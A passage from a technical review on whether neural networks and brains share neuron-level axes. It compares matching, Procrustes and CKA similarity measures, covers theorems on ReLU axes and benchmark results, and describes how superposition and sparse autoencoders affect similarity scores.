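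Brown and colleagues also found that, at all but the narrowest widths, two untrained networks had a higher matched correlation than two trained ones. They see this as evidence against convergent learning at the level of neurons. In contrast, Kapoor and colleagues found that untrained networks scored consistently lower than trained ones on all their measures, including unit matching.

Both groups compared trained with untrained pairs, so different baselines can't explain this disagreement. Width might explain it, because Brown and colleagues also found higher scores for trained networks at the narrowest widths. But ResNet18's layers have 64 to 512 channels, which is comparable to a ResNet20 at several times its standard width. The datasets and the way of averaging over layers also differed, and nobody appears to have changed these one at a time.

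A high matched correlation between untrained networks is weak evidence against shared learning. A first-layer filter that covers 3×3 pixels in three colors has only 27 weights. With hundreds of random filters in each network, many will resemble a filter in the other network by chance, and correlations between neighboring pixels make their responses even more alike. Training can replace these random filters with more specialized ones that have fewer accidental matches, so the matched correlation could fall even as the networks learn some of the same features. Running the rotation test on untrained pairs would show how much of their matched correlation depends on the neuron axes.

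### Freezing the early layers

Brown and colleagues trained one network, then copied its first few blocks of layers into a second network and froze them. They trained the rest of the second network from new random weights. Freezing only two blocks significantly raised the matched correlation between the two networks, both for a ConvNeXt trained on CIFAR-10 and for a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

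Brown and colleagues say they average the matched correlation over layers in all their experiments. If this average includes the frozen layers, part of the increase is automatic, since those layers are identical. But Brown and colleagues also connected the early layers of one network directly to the later layers of the other, without reordering any units or training a connection. The error was lower when the networks shared the same frozen blocks, which is better evidence that the layers after those blocks had developed similar axes.

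One hypothesis was that the residual stream carries the axes of the frozen layers forward, because later blocks add their outputs to the same vector. Brown and colleagues tested this by removing the nonlinearities that a standard ResNet-20 applies to its residual stream. This made little difference, so they concluded that a fully linear residual stream doesn't cause the effect. A simpler explanation is that later layers learn from the coordinates they receive. If two networks have different early features, their later layers receive different inputs, and the differences can accumulate with depth. This would also fit the decline in matched correlation across layers.

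Freezing weights makes neurons comparable across training runs with little compute. However, the neurons agree partly because the runs share weights, so this agreement isn't evidence that independently trained networks would develop the same neurons.

### Universal neurons in language models

Much of the interest in shared neurons comes from interpretability research, where a neuron that occurs in many models seems more worth studying than one that occurs by accident. According to *Contravariance Theory*, Wu and colleagues found in 2020 that language models with different architectures could have similar overall representations even when their individual neurons differed.

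Gurnee and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons that recur across GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds. They measured correlations between neurons over 100 million tokens of text. For each neuron, they took the highest correlation with any neuron in another model and subtracted the highest correlation available after a random rotation. They called a neuron universal if this difference, averaged over the other models, was above 0.5. Only 1% to 5% of neurons qualified. Many of these had a recognizable function, such as responding to a particular token or to a position in the text.

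Because this is semi-matching with a large number of candidates, a baseline is essential. The 1% to 5% figure depends on the cutoff of 0.5. A neuron with a difference of 0.4 isn't counted, even though it also has more in common with its partner than chance would predict. A layer's average can be close to chance even when a few matches are real, for example if 3% of its neurons have near-perfect counterparts and the others are unrelated.

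More recently, Kapoor and colleagues compared Pythia-160m language models trained from different seeds, using a benchmark of short sentences. Unit matching again gave lower scores than Procrustes, and Procrustes scored nearly as high as an unrestricted linear map. They ran the rotation test only on the vision models, so the unit-matching scores don't show whether the language models share axes. Procrustes similarity peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens of training, then leveled off or fell slightly, while the models' predictions kept improving up to 300 billion tokens.

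### Why axes might converge

*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) examines whether neural tuning is arbitrary or privileged. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* points out that class-selective neurons also appear in artificial networks that have no information about which categories matter to people. The importance of faces and food to humans could explain why some neurons in the brain respond selectively to them, but an explanation that covers both brains and artificial networks has to involve something more general.

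#### Nonnegative activations

Kapoor and colleagues suggest that separately trained networks share axes partly because ReLU outputs are never negative. The only rotations or reflections that keep every nonnegative vector nonnegative are permutations. So if two ReLU layers have the same geometry and their activations fill the whole nonnegative region, they must have the same axes.

Real activations may not fill this region. The points $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, and all points between them, keep positive coordinates after a rotation by 20 degrees. The argument therefore still allows some rotations unless some activations lie close to the axes. Sparse activations help because a stimulus that activates only one unit produces an activation vector exactly on an axis.

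Kapoor and colleagues suggest that vision transformers lack shared axes because they use GELU instead of ReLU and often have no nonlinearity in the penultimate layer. GELU alone is not a convincing explanation, since permutations are the only invertible linear maps that commute with it, so it should also favor the neuron axes. It seems more likely that Kapoor and colleagues tested the wrong part of the network. They tested the class token, which is in the residual stream, while GELU acts in the hidden layers of the transformer's MLP blocks (small feedforward networks that add their output to the stream).

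#### Minimal solutions to hard tasks

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi prove that shared axes can follow from a much looser similarity. They show that if an affine map turns one network's pre-ReLU activations into the other's in each of two consecutive layers, then every used unit in one network has a counterpart in the other that is identical up to scale. A unit counts as used if its pre-ReLU activation is positive for some stimuli and negative for others, and at least one of its outgoing weights is nonzero.

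The proof relies on the creases that ReLU creates. When a unit's value $z_j$ passes through zero, the slope of its effect on the next layer changes, so a plot of the next layer's values against the current layer's has a crease along $z_j = 0$. An invertible affine map can stretch and tilt the plot but can't remove the crease. If the two networks' next layers are affinely related, their creases must therefore be in the same places. This means the other network has a unit that is zero exactly where $z_j$ is zero, and that unit has to be a multiple of $z_j$.

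In the 45-degree example, suppose the units' values are inputs to a ReLU and the stimuli cover the whole plane. Network A then has creases at $c = 0$ and $s = 0$, while network B has them at $c + s = 0$ and $s - c = 0$. If both networks use both units, no affine map can relate their next layers. CKA can then detect a difference in the next layer that it could not detect in this one.

Yamins and Nayebi express the guaranteed share of matched units as $m/d$, where $d$ is the width of the layer and $m$ is the fewest units this type of network can use to reach the same loss. A harder task raises $m$. Yamins and Nayebi count duplicate units once and allow a unit's counterpart to have the opposite sign. Duplicates and opposite signs can each lower the matched correlation, so it can be below 1 even when the guaranteed share is 100%.

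Another theorem drops the assumption that neighboring layers are already similar. It assumes only that the networks are affinely related at the final layer compared and that every layer is minimal, meaning roughly that no unit's function is redundant given the others. The earlier layers must then share axes too, except for a set of weights with measure zero. Weights drawn at random from any smooth distribution would almost never fall in this set. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that training, which doesn't draw weights at random, could favor these exceptions, but they see no reason to expect it to.

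#### Testing the minimality premise

Yamins and Nayebi argue that $m/d$ is probably moderate or high in practice. They point out that layer widths are small compared with the variety of images in ImageNet, and that larger language models keep improving, so the extra capacity must be useful. The improvement in larger models shows that $m$ grows with width, but not that it grows as fast as $d$.

The networks that Brown and colleagues trained give a rough upper limit on $m$. At the loss a standard ResNet20 reaches on CIFAR-10, $m$ can't exceed that network's width. In a version 32 times as wide, the theorem therefore guarantees a match at that loss for at most 1/32 of the units, or about 3%. The wide network usually reaches a lower loss, which may require more units, so the guarantee at its own loss could be stronger. Still, if a network is much wider than it needs to be, the theorem can leave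 most of its axes unconstrained, which would fit a matched correlation well above chance but far from 1.

The theorems also assume exact affine similarity, which real networks don't have. Yamins and Nayebi therefore prove an approximate version. If $e$ is the mismatch at layer $s$, then the share of units in an earlier layer $r$ that match with accuracy of at least $\theta$ is at least

$$1 - \frac{e^2 \prod_{\ell=r}^{s-1} L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2\, d_r},$$

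where $d_r$ is the width of layer $r$ and $L_\ell$ limits how much the mismatch can grow from layer $\ell + 1$ back to layer $\ell$. The product can become enormous. With ten layers, $L_\ell = 2$ throughout, 512 units and $\theta = 0.9$, the formula guarantees nothing unless $e$ is below about 0.002. Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate these constants for real networks, so it is unclear whether the guarantee ever applies to a deep one.

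Yamins and Nayebi connect the theory to an experiment by Thobani and colleagues on AlexNet-like networks trained from different seeds. Linear maps between the networks worked well just before each nonlinearity but much less well just after it. This drop is evidence that the networks' axes differ, because if they matched fully, with positive scaling, the linear map would work just as well after ReLU as before. It is weaker evidence for Yamins and Nayebi's interpretation, that the task uses the nonlinearities. They argue that perfect similarity after the nonlinearities would make them irrelevant, but two identical networks agree perfectly after every nonlinearity, however much the task depends on it.

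#### Task difficulty or early training

Tests on different datasets offer some support for the idea that hard tasks force networks to share axes. For all four networks in the table above, the largest advantage of the original axes over rotated ones was greater on ImageNet than on CIFAR-100. ImageNet is the harder task, but its images also differ in size and number, so difficulty may not be the cause. Yamins and Nayebi also cite work by Huang and colleagues, who found that harder tasks made the dynamics of recurrent networks more similar across seeds even as the weights became more different.

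Kapoor and colleagues consider their training results evidence against this idea. Most of the similarity appears in the first epoch, but if the difficulty of the task made networks converge, they should continue to converge as they get better at it. They think shared input statistics, architecture and early training dynamics matter more. The Pythia models are clearer evidence still, since they stopped becoming more similar long before they stopped improving.

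This is a good argument against task performance as the main cause of shared geometry, but it's less decisive about shared axes, which Procrustes can't detect. The theorem also gives only a minimum, so networks could reach that level early and then stay there. A more direct test would track the matched correlation and its rotated baseline throughout training. If difficulty causes the axes to align, the gap between them should keep growing as the loss falls.

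#### Training networks toward or away from given axes

*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* changes the axes directly to test the hypothesis that privileged axes improve performance when something about the network, such as its activation function, breaks rotational symmetry. The networks learn to classify CIFAR-10 images while an extra loss term either maximizes or minimizes their soft matching score with a reference network.

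If the hypothesis is right, moving away from the reference axes should reduce accuracy. But the soft matching score depends on geometry as well as axes. A network's score can fall because its axes rotate or because it represents different information, and losing useful information would reduce accuracy even if axes didn't matter. Holding Procrustes similarity to the reference constant makes the effect of the axes easier to isolate. Training a third group toward a randomly rotated version of the reference would also help. Both groups would have the same target geometry, so a consistent difference in accuracy between this group and the one trained toward the original axes would have to come from the axes.

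## When the choice of measure changes the conclusion

Neuroscientists often test an artificial network as a model of the brain by checking how well its activations predict recorded brain activity. Some results are puzzling. Networks trained to recognize objects predict activity in the ventral visual stream, which supports object recognition, but they also predict activity in the dorsal and lateral streams, which neuroscientists traditionally associate with guiding actions and perceiving other people. Convolutional networks were partly inspired by the visual system, yet vision transformers predict brain activity just as well. Khosla and Williams asked whether the models are equally good or whether the usual measures are too permissive to tell them apart.

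### Four image models and three visual streams

They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, which also supplied the voxels for the partial matching experiments. Four participants saw the same 1,000 images three times each. The models were two convolutional networks (AlexNet and ResNet50), a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a hybrid that feeds ResNet50's feature maps into a transformer. All four models were trained to classify ImageNet photographs.

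Khosla and Williams compared each model's penultimate layer with each stream using linear prediction and soft matching. For linear prediction, they fitted a regression from all of the model's units to each voxel on 70% of the images, tuned it on another 10%, and correlated its predictions with the measured responses on the rest.

Linear prediction scores differed little between models or between streams. Under soft matching, the convolutional networks matched the ventral stream better than the transformers did, and all the models matched the ventral stream better than the other two streams. Khosla and Williams call these differences significant but give no numbers for them in the text.

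The two measures differ in more than their sensitivity to axes, so this result doesn't establish that the convolutional networks share more axes with the brain. Linear prediction runs only from the model to the brain, so it doesn't penalize a model for units that have no counterpart there, whereas soft matching gives every unit weight. If the model is the earlier layer $\{a, b\}$ and the brain region is $\{a\}$, linear prediction is perfect, but the soft matching score is 0.5. CKA also falls, to 0.71, even though it ignores axes. Including CKA or Procrustes distance in the brain comparison would help test whether shared axes explain the result, because both are symmetric like soft matching but ignore rotations.

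The choice of layer may also have put the transformers at a disadvantage. The penultimate layers of AlexNet and ResNet50 follow a ReLU, which favors the neuron axes. In a vision transformer, the penultimate layer is usually the class token, where Kapoor and colleagues found that rotation made no significant difference to the matching score. A transformer's MLP neurons would be a fairer comparison.

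Khosla and Williams note that the soft matching results agree with our intuitions about these models and brain regions. That makes the results plausible, but it's a weak reason to trust the measure. If we prefer soft matching because it ranks the ventral stream as most similar to the models, we can't also use that ranking as independent evidence of the similarity.

### Axes shared by brains and networks

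The rotation test is better evidence about axes because it compares a representation with a rotated copy of itself. Khosla and colleagues examined several types of neural data, along with networks trained on natural images or sounds. They found that axes were consistent between individuals, between networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. Their axis measures also distinguished between models that standard measures rated as fitting the brain similarly well.

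They argue that these axes have practical advantages, including fewer active neurons and less wiring to downstream areas. In the 45-degree example, a downstream neuron that reads out an object's color needs a connection to only one unit in network A, but to both units in network B. In a randomly rotated layer of 1,000 units, it would need connections to practically all of them, and CKA does not measure this difference in wiring.

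De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues found a weaker effect in language models (*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, 2026). They compared 12 models with fMRI recordings of people reading sentences. For each voxel in the brain's language network, they picked the model unit with the highest absolute correlation on some passages and measured the correlation on the others. Randomly rotating the models' activations lowered the mean correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. The correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments.

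The effect is consistent but tiny. A correlation of 0.07 means a unit accounts for about 0.5% of a voxel's variance, even though de Varda and colleagues used only the most reliable fifth of the language-selective voxels. When they trained a rotation to maximize the score, it did better than the original axes in every model. They note that the original axes come much closer to the best possible alignment in vision networks and sensory brain areas.

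### What a voxel's axis represents

A serious objection to all the fMRI evidence is that a voxel isn't a neuron. It reflects the combined activity of tens or hundreds of thousands of neurons over several seconds. If neuron $j$ has activation $x_j$, we can approximate a voxel's response as

$$v = \sum_j w_j x_j, \qquad w_j \ge 0.$$

Going from neurons to voxels mixes units, which is the kind of change permutation-based measures are meant to detect. Two brains with identical neurons could have different voxel tuning just because their neurons were in different positions. A matching score between a model's units and a set of voxels, whether high or low, therefore doesn't show whether any of the model's units resemble neurons.

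However, the drop in the average score after rotating the model suggests that voxels don't combine neurons at random. If they did, voxel axes would have no special relationship to the model's axes, and rotation should hardly affect the score. Neurons with similar tuning often sit close together in the cortex, as in patches that respond to faces, so a voxel there can have similar tuning. On this interpretation, the shared axes partly reflect which kinds of neurons cluster together. This is a real finding about the brain, but it doesn't show that single-neuron tuning is shared.

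The rotation could also lower the score for a less interesting reason. Because the weights are never negative, all the voxels share a component that follows the region's overall activity. If one model unit also follows this activity, it will match many voxels, and the rotation could lower the score just by spreading that unit's signal over many units. To check this, one could subtract the average over voxels from the response to each stimulus and repeat the rotation test.

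Recordings of single neurons avoid this problem. *Contravariance Theory* cites the best-known example, in which networks trained only on downstream tasks develop early-layer units that detect edges, as neurons in the primary visual cortex do. This is direct evidence of shared tuning, but only for an early visual area, where neuroscientists already agree that tuning is meaningful.

### The case for geometry

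Most single-neuron recordings capture only a small fraction of a region's neurons, which is a much bigger problem for unit matching than for measures that compare geometry. Suppose two animals have identical populations of one million neurons, each with its own distinct tuning curve, and we record 100 random neurons from each animal. The expected number of recorded neurons whose counterparts were also recorded is $100 \times 100 / 1{,}000{,}000 = 0.01$. The two samples would almost certainly contain no true pairs, so a one-to-one matching score would be near chance even though the populations are identical.

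We can still estimate the distances between stimuli well from such a sample. The squared distance between the responses to two stimuli is a sum of squared differences over neurons, so a random sample of neurons is enough to estimate its average per neuron. If the differences are roughly Gaussian and independent, the estimate from 100 neurons has a typical error of $\sqrt{2/100}$, or 14%, whether the region has ten thousand neurons or ten million. Matching can also work with small samples if many neurons have nearly the same tuning, because a recorded neuron may have a close substitute in the other sample. How often this happens varies by brain region.

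Geometry can even survive the mixing in voxels. Let $d_j$ be the difference in neuron $j$'s response to two stimuli. If a voxel's weights are independent draws with mean $\mu$ and variance $\tau^2$, its expected squared difference is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_j w_j d_j\Big)^2\Big] = \tau^2 \sum_j d_j^2 + \mu^2 \Big(\sum_j d_j\Big)^2.$$

The first term is proportional to the true squared distance between the two stimuli. The second term exaggerates differences in overall activity. It affects all voxels equally on average, so we can remove it by subtracting the mean over voxels from each response pattern. The expected squared distances are then proportional to the true ones, although no voxel has the tuning of any neuron.

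This calculation assumes that neurons with similar tuning don't cluster. In the primary visual cortex, preferred orientation changes over a fraction of a millimeter, while preferred position in the visual field changes more gradually. Averaging within a voxel therefore cancels more of the orientation signal than of the position signal, and the measured geometry exaggerates position. The same clustering that makes voxel axes meaningful distorts voxel geometry. The geometry is most reliable when voxels mix neurons at random, but then we can't infer anything about a neuron's axis from a voxel's axis.

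Another argument for geometry is that it determines what a linear decoder can extract. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* relates CKA, Procrustes distance and similar measures to such decoders. The connection is easy to derive for linear CKA. Give every stimulus a random target value, with mean 0 and variance 1, and collect these values in a vector $z$. A simple decoder weights each unit by its dot product with the targets, so the weights are $X^\top z$ and the predictions are $XX^\top z$. The expected dot product between the predictions from two networks is

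$$\mathbb{E}\big[(XX^\top z)^\top (YY^\top z)\big] = \operatorname{tr}(XX^\top YY^\top) = \lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2.$$

This is the numerator of CKA, and dividing by the typical size of each network's predictions gives the full formula. CKA therefore measures how well two networks' decoders agree, averaged over random tasks. If a later layer has access to every unit, decoder agreement is a sensible definition of having the same information. But the average includes tasks that no animal or network needs to solve, and the decoder can use any number of connections. Khosla and colleagues' argument about wiring applies when connections are limited.

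Shared geometry may also explain much of the resemblance between networks and brains. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. They found that the dimensions most similar to human brain activity were also those that recurred across networks. Reducing a network to fewer than 10 of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. Advocates of geometry can take this as evidence of a common core that matching individual units would not reveal. But it also means that the similarity score depends very little on anything outside those few dimensions, which may be one reason such different models get similar scores.

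### Does better separation make a measure more correct?

Soft matching separated models and streams that linear prediction couldn't, but a measure that separates more hypotheses isn't necessarily more accurate. To judge accuracy, we need cases where we know the right answer independently of the measure. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* proposes that a good measure should group models that share an architecture and training method, and separate those that don't. It should also match the same brain region across people and distinguish different regions. *Measuring the Measures* (2025) also tests how well measures separate model families, using 35 vision models.

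Model families are an imperfect ground truth because superficial differences can also identify them. Checking whether a layer has any negative activations would separate most ReLU networks from vision transformers without revealing anything about what they represent. The brain regions are a better test because anatomists define them without reference to the models, but a measure could still do well just by detecting differences in recording noise between regions.

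Similarity measures can also be judged by how they relate to a network's behavior. *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* proposes that a measure should be sensitive to changes that affect what a network does and insensitive to changes that don't. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) also judge measures by their relation to function in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*.

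Two networks can behave alike even when their representations differ. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), pairs with representational similarity close to 1 almost always had high functional similarity, but so did many pairs with low representational similarity. So a matching measure isn't necessarily wrong if it gives a low score to two networks with the same accuracy.

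### Results from the ReSi benchmark

The broadest comparison is by Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, who evaluated 24 measures on graph, language and vision models. Their six tests ask whether a measure can:

- predict how much two models differ in accuracy
- predict how much their individual outputs differ
- separate models trained on correct labels from models trained on partly or fully random ones
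- separate models that rely to different degrees on a "shortcut," an artificial feature that gives away the label
- separate models trained with different amounts of data augmentation (altered copies of the training examples)
- give lower similarity to layers that are further apart in the same network

All tests except the last used final hidden layers. The table gives detailed results for one model per data type: GraphSAGE on a graph dataset (Flickr), BERT on movie-review sentences and ResNet18 on 100 ImageNet classes. Each cell lists the graph, language and vision results in that order. The accuracy, output and layer rows are correlations. The other three rows measure how well the groups separate, where 1 is perfect.

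| Test | Permutation Procrustes | One-to-one correlation | Semi-matching | Orthogonal Procrustes | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.19 / −0.09 / 0.07 | 0.35 / −0.33 / 0.21 | 0.33 / −0.33 / 0.27 | 0.28 / −0.14 / 0.21 | 0.27 / −0.06 / 0.36 |
| Outputs | −0.10 / 0.04 / 0.18 | 0.50 / −0.01 / 0.28 | 0.53 / −0.01 / 0.45 | 0.63 / 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.58 / 0.48 / 0.30 |
| Random labels | 0.90 / 0.45 / 0.70 | 0.46 / 0.44 / 0.72 | 0.45 / 0.48 / 0.72 | 0.43 / 0.49 / 0.72 | 0.66 / 0.59 / 1.00 |
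| Shortcuts | 1.00 / 0.55 / 0.72 | 1.00 / 0.36 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.34 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.43 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.38 / 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.69 / 0.31 / 0.41 | 0.72 / 0.34 / 0.46 | 0.58 / 0.41 / 0.45 | 0.76 / 0.52 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.61 / 0.90 |
| Layer distance | 0.68 / 0.75 / 0.20 | 0.80 / 0.99 / 0.01 | 0.89 / 0.95 / 0.11 | 0.98 / 0.99 / 0.55 | 0.89 / 0.96 / 0.87 |

ReSi doesn't include Khosla and Williams's soft matching distance. Its "soft correlation match" is Li and colleagues' semi-matching score.

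The matching measures do best when tested against ResNet18's outputs, where semi-matching has the highest correlation of all 24 measures. On BERT's outputs, both correlation-based matching scores are useless, while CKA and orthogonal Procrustes work fairly well. This may be because ResNet18's final hidden layer follows a ReLU, whereas the BERT vector is a class token from the residual stream, whose axes may be less consistent between training runs. When tested against BERT's accuracy, the matching scores are the reverse of what they should be, with higher similarity for pairs whose accuracies differ more.

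These correlations are less certain than they look. Klabunde and colleagues trained ten models per dataset for the accuracy and output tests, which gives 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each model appears in nine of them. Which of the 24 measures does best on a single dataset is also partly luck.

In the layer test, the matching scores are close to 0 for ResNet18 and close to 1 for BERT. This difference probably comes from the networks, not from a fault in the measures. Each layer transforms the output of the one before, so it makes sense for the geometry to change gradually, but a unit in one convolutional layer need not resemble any unit in the next. In BERT, each layer adds to the same residual stream, so a coordinate can keep much of its tuning from layer to layer.

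The gap between permutation Procrustes and orthogonal Procrustes is harder to interpret because Klabunde and colleagues center and scale the activations for orthogonal Procrustes, but apparently not for the permutation version. Scaling matters a great deal, since another version of Procrustes in the benchmark, which differs from the orthogonal one only in preprocessing, has a correlation of −0.18 with the graph model's output differences, compared with 0.63 for orthogonal Procrustes. The correlation-based scores avoid this problem.

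No measure was best for every model and dataset. CKA ranked first on language, eighth on vision and eleventh on graphs. The best measure for vision was Jaccard similarity, which compares each stimulus's nearest neighbors in the two networks without matching units.

The benchmark also favors geometry because a linear classifier usually follows the final hidden layer, so two models could have different axes in that layer and still make identical predictions. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* tests function more directly by disabling groups of units and checking whether similarity scores track the change in performance. This shows which of the available information the network uses.

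None of ReSi's tests includes pairs of layers with the same geometry but different axes, which would be the natural test for a permutation-based measure. Such pairs are easy to make by rotating a trained layer's activations by known amounts. It is harder to find a separate reason to count the rotated version as different, such as the amount of wiring it needs or the effect of disabling single units.

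## How superposition lowers similarity scores

Superposition can make two networks differ in their geometry as well as their neurons, even when they represent exactly the same features, whereas a rotation changes only the neurons. When the geometry differs, rotation-invariant measures give low scores along with the permutation-based ones.

### The mixing model

Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if every feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how active the feature is. In matrix form,

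$$x = W f,$$

where $f$ holds the values of $F$ features for one stimulus, $x$ holds the activations of $N$ neurons, and each column of the mixing matrix $W$ is one feature's direction. In superposition, $W$ has more columns than rows. The features themselves can be complicated nonlinear functions of the input, because only the step from features to activations has to be linear.

Two networks represent the same features if $f$ is the same in both for every stimulus. Their mixing matrices can still differ, for example because training started from different random weights. If the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the covariances between the neurons of networks A and B are the entries of $W_A W_B^\top$, and the covariances within each network are the entries of $W_A W_A^\top$ and $W_B W_B^\top$. The standard similarity scores depend only on these three matrices.

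### Three features in two neurons

Suppose two networks each represent three such features with two neurons. Network A has $f_1$ and $f_2$ on its axes and $f_3$ on the diagonal. Network B has $f_3$ and $f_2$ on its axes and $f_1$ on the diagonal:

$$W_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0.71 \\ 0 & 1 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & 0 & 1 \\ 0.71 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every neuron has a variance of 1.5, so dividing the entries of $W_A W_B^\top$ by 1.5 gives the correlations:

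| | B: unit 1 | B: unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A: unit 1 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| A: unit 2 | 0.47 | 0.67 |

The best pairing is first with first and second with second, for a matched correlation of 0.80.

No rotation makes these two networks more similar, unlike in the 45-degree example, where rotating one network made the two identical. For matrices scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1, we can convert Procrustes distance into a similarity, $1 - d_{\mathcal{O}}^2/2$, which equals the sum of the singular values of $W_A W_B^\top$ divided by 3, the total variance in each network. $W_A W_B^\top$ is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, so its singular values add up to its trace, 2.41, and the best rotation leaves the network unchanged. The similarity is therefore also 0.80. The squared entries of $W_A W_B^\top$ add up to 4, and the two factors in CKA's denominator multiply to 5, so CKA is 0.80 as well.

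The two networks' representations differ in geometry. A stimulus that activates only $f_1$, with a value of 1, and one that does the same for $f_2$ are 1.41 apart in network A but 0.77 apart in network B. Even an unrestricted linear map from A's neurons explains only 72% of the variance in B's, because each network compresses three dimensions into two and loses a different one. For example, if $f_1$ and $f_2$ both fall by 0.5 while $f_3$ rises by 0.71, A's activations stay the same but B's change.

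Whether 0.80 is a misleading score depends on how the features are distributed, which none of these measures can detect. Suppose first that the features are independent Gaussian variables. Then no method can recover the information A has lost, and the networks do contain different information. It isn't clear what "the same features" means in this case, because any rotation of the three features gives three new ones that are also independent and Gaussian.

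Now suppose that each stimulus activates exactly one feature, with a value of 1.73 or −1.73 equally often. The features are still uncorrelated with unit variance, so the scores don't change. But every activation vector lies on one of three lines, one per feature, so we can recover the feature and its value from either network. The two networks contain the same information, and a matched correlation between the recovered features would be 1.

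### When sparse features are recoverable

When two features can be active at once, the activations no longer determine which features are active. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ both equal 1, network A's activations are $(1, 1)$, which $f_3$ alone would also produce at 1.41. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) rules this out with the spark condition, which requires that two different feature vectors with at most $k$ active features never produce the same activations. This is true if any $2k$ columns of $W$ are linearly independent, which requires at least $2k$ neurons. Two neurons are therefore enough for one active feature but not for two.

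The spark condition guarantees only that there is a single right answer. Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that practical methods can find that answer when $N$ is at least a constant times $k \ln(F/k)$ and the directions in $W$ are sufficiently spread out. For 1,000 features with 10 active at a time, $k \ln(F/k)$ is about 46. So a layer with far fewer neurons than features can in principle preserve all the features, as long as few are active at once.

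These results assume that we know $W$, which we don't for a trained network. Hillar and Sommer proved that the features and $W$ are both unique, up to numbering and scaling, if $W$ satisfies the spark condition and the data include $k + 1$ random examples of every possible set of $k$ active features. That is six stimuli in the three-feature example with one active feature, and about $3 \times 10^{24}$ with 10 active features out of 1,000, although these numbers are sufficient, not necessary. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends this result to noisy data, where recovery is approximate.

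A sparse autoencoder has to learn the directions and also compute the feature values in a single pass. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that the usual encoder, a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, can't always find the best sparse code, even when compressed sensing can. For example, suppose only one feature in Network A is active at a time, with values of either sign and any size, and a ReLU encoder needs an entry that responds only to positive $f_1$. The entry must stay at zero for both positive and negative $f_2$, so it can't give any weight to unit 2. But then it also responds to $f_3$, which activates unit 1 too. A negative bias would suppress only weak responses to $f_3$. A TopK encoder, which keeps only the $k$ largest entries, solves this case with $k = 1$, because the entry whose direction matches the active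 feature is always the largest.

The difference can be enormous in larger dictionaries. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated data from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Here $k\ln(F/k)$ is about 102, so the problem is close to the limit. When all features were equally frequent, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, while three other designs recovered almost none. When a few features were common and most were rare, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%. All four explained 71% of the variance in the activations. An SAE can evidently reconstruct a layer fairly well while missing most of its features, and the ones it finds are mostly common.

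Features that depend on one another cause another problem. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes absorption, in which an SAE feature for a general concept fails to activate because a more specific one activates in its place. Training for sparsity favors this whenever features form a hierarchy, since using one entry is sparser than using two.

### How far scores can fall

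*Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) derives general formulas for this effect. For uncorrelated features, as the number of stimuli grows, CKA approaches the cosine similarity between $W_A^\top W_A$ and $W_B^\top W_B$, which hold the dot products between feature directions in each network. This limit depends only on how each network arranges the features. Representational similarity analysis has the same limit if it correlates dot products between stimuli.

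If both mixing matrices have independent Gaussian entries, the expected CKA is approximately

$$\frac{N}{N + F + 1}.$$

With 100 neurons and 1,000 shared features, this similarity score is only 0.09. The matched correlation is similarly low. Each neuron's weights are then a random vector in 1,000 dimensions, so the formula for chance matches gives an average best correlation of at most about 0.10.

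Superposition doesn't cause all of this decline. With as many neurons as features, the formula still gives only 0.50, because a random Gaussian matrix stretches some directions much more than others. If each network instead projected the features onto a random subspace without stretching them, the expected CKA would be $N/F$, which is 1 when $N = F$.

Compression can also reverse a similarity ranking. Suppose three networks each have 1,000 features, of which 50 are active at a time. By the same reasoning, a network with 450 neurons has an expected CKA of 0.20 with a 150-neuron network that has exactly the same features, but 0.22 with another 450-neuron network that shares only 70% of its features. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations. However, the smaller network has only about $k \ln(F/k)$ neurons, and the true threshold for recovery could be higher by a constant factor.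 If it is, the smaller network has lost information, and its lower score partly reflects that loss.

*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, by Longon, Klindt and Khosla, calculates how much superposition lowers the correlation between matched neurons. If one network gives each feature its own neuron and the other mixes $n$ features equally in each neuron, the correlation is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.58 for three features. In a second example, both networks mix two features equally in each neuron, but one groups them as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, while the other groups them as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on. Matched neurons then have one feature in common and a correlation of 0.5.

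The low score in the second example reflects a real difference in what the networks encode, so no SAE could remove it. Features 1 and 2 have the same direction in the first network, so it is impossible to determine from its activations which one is active, even when only one is. The second network distinguishes them because they are in different groups.

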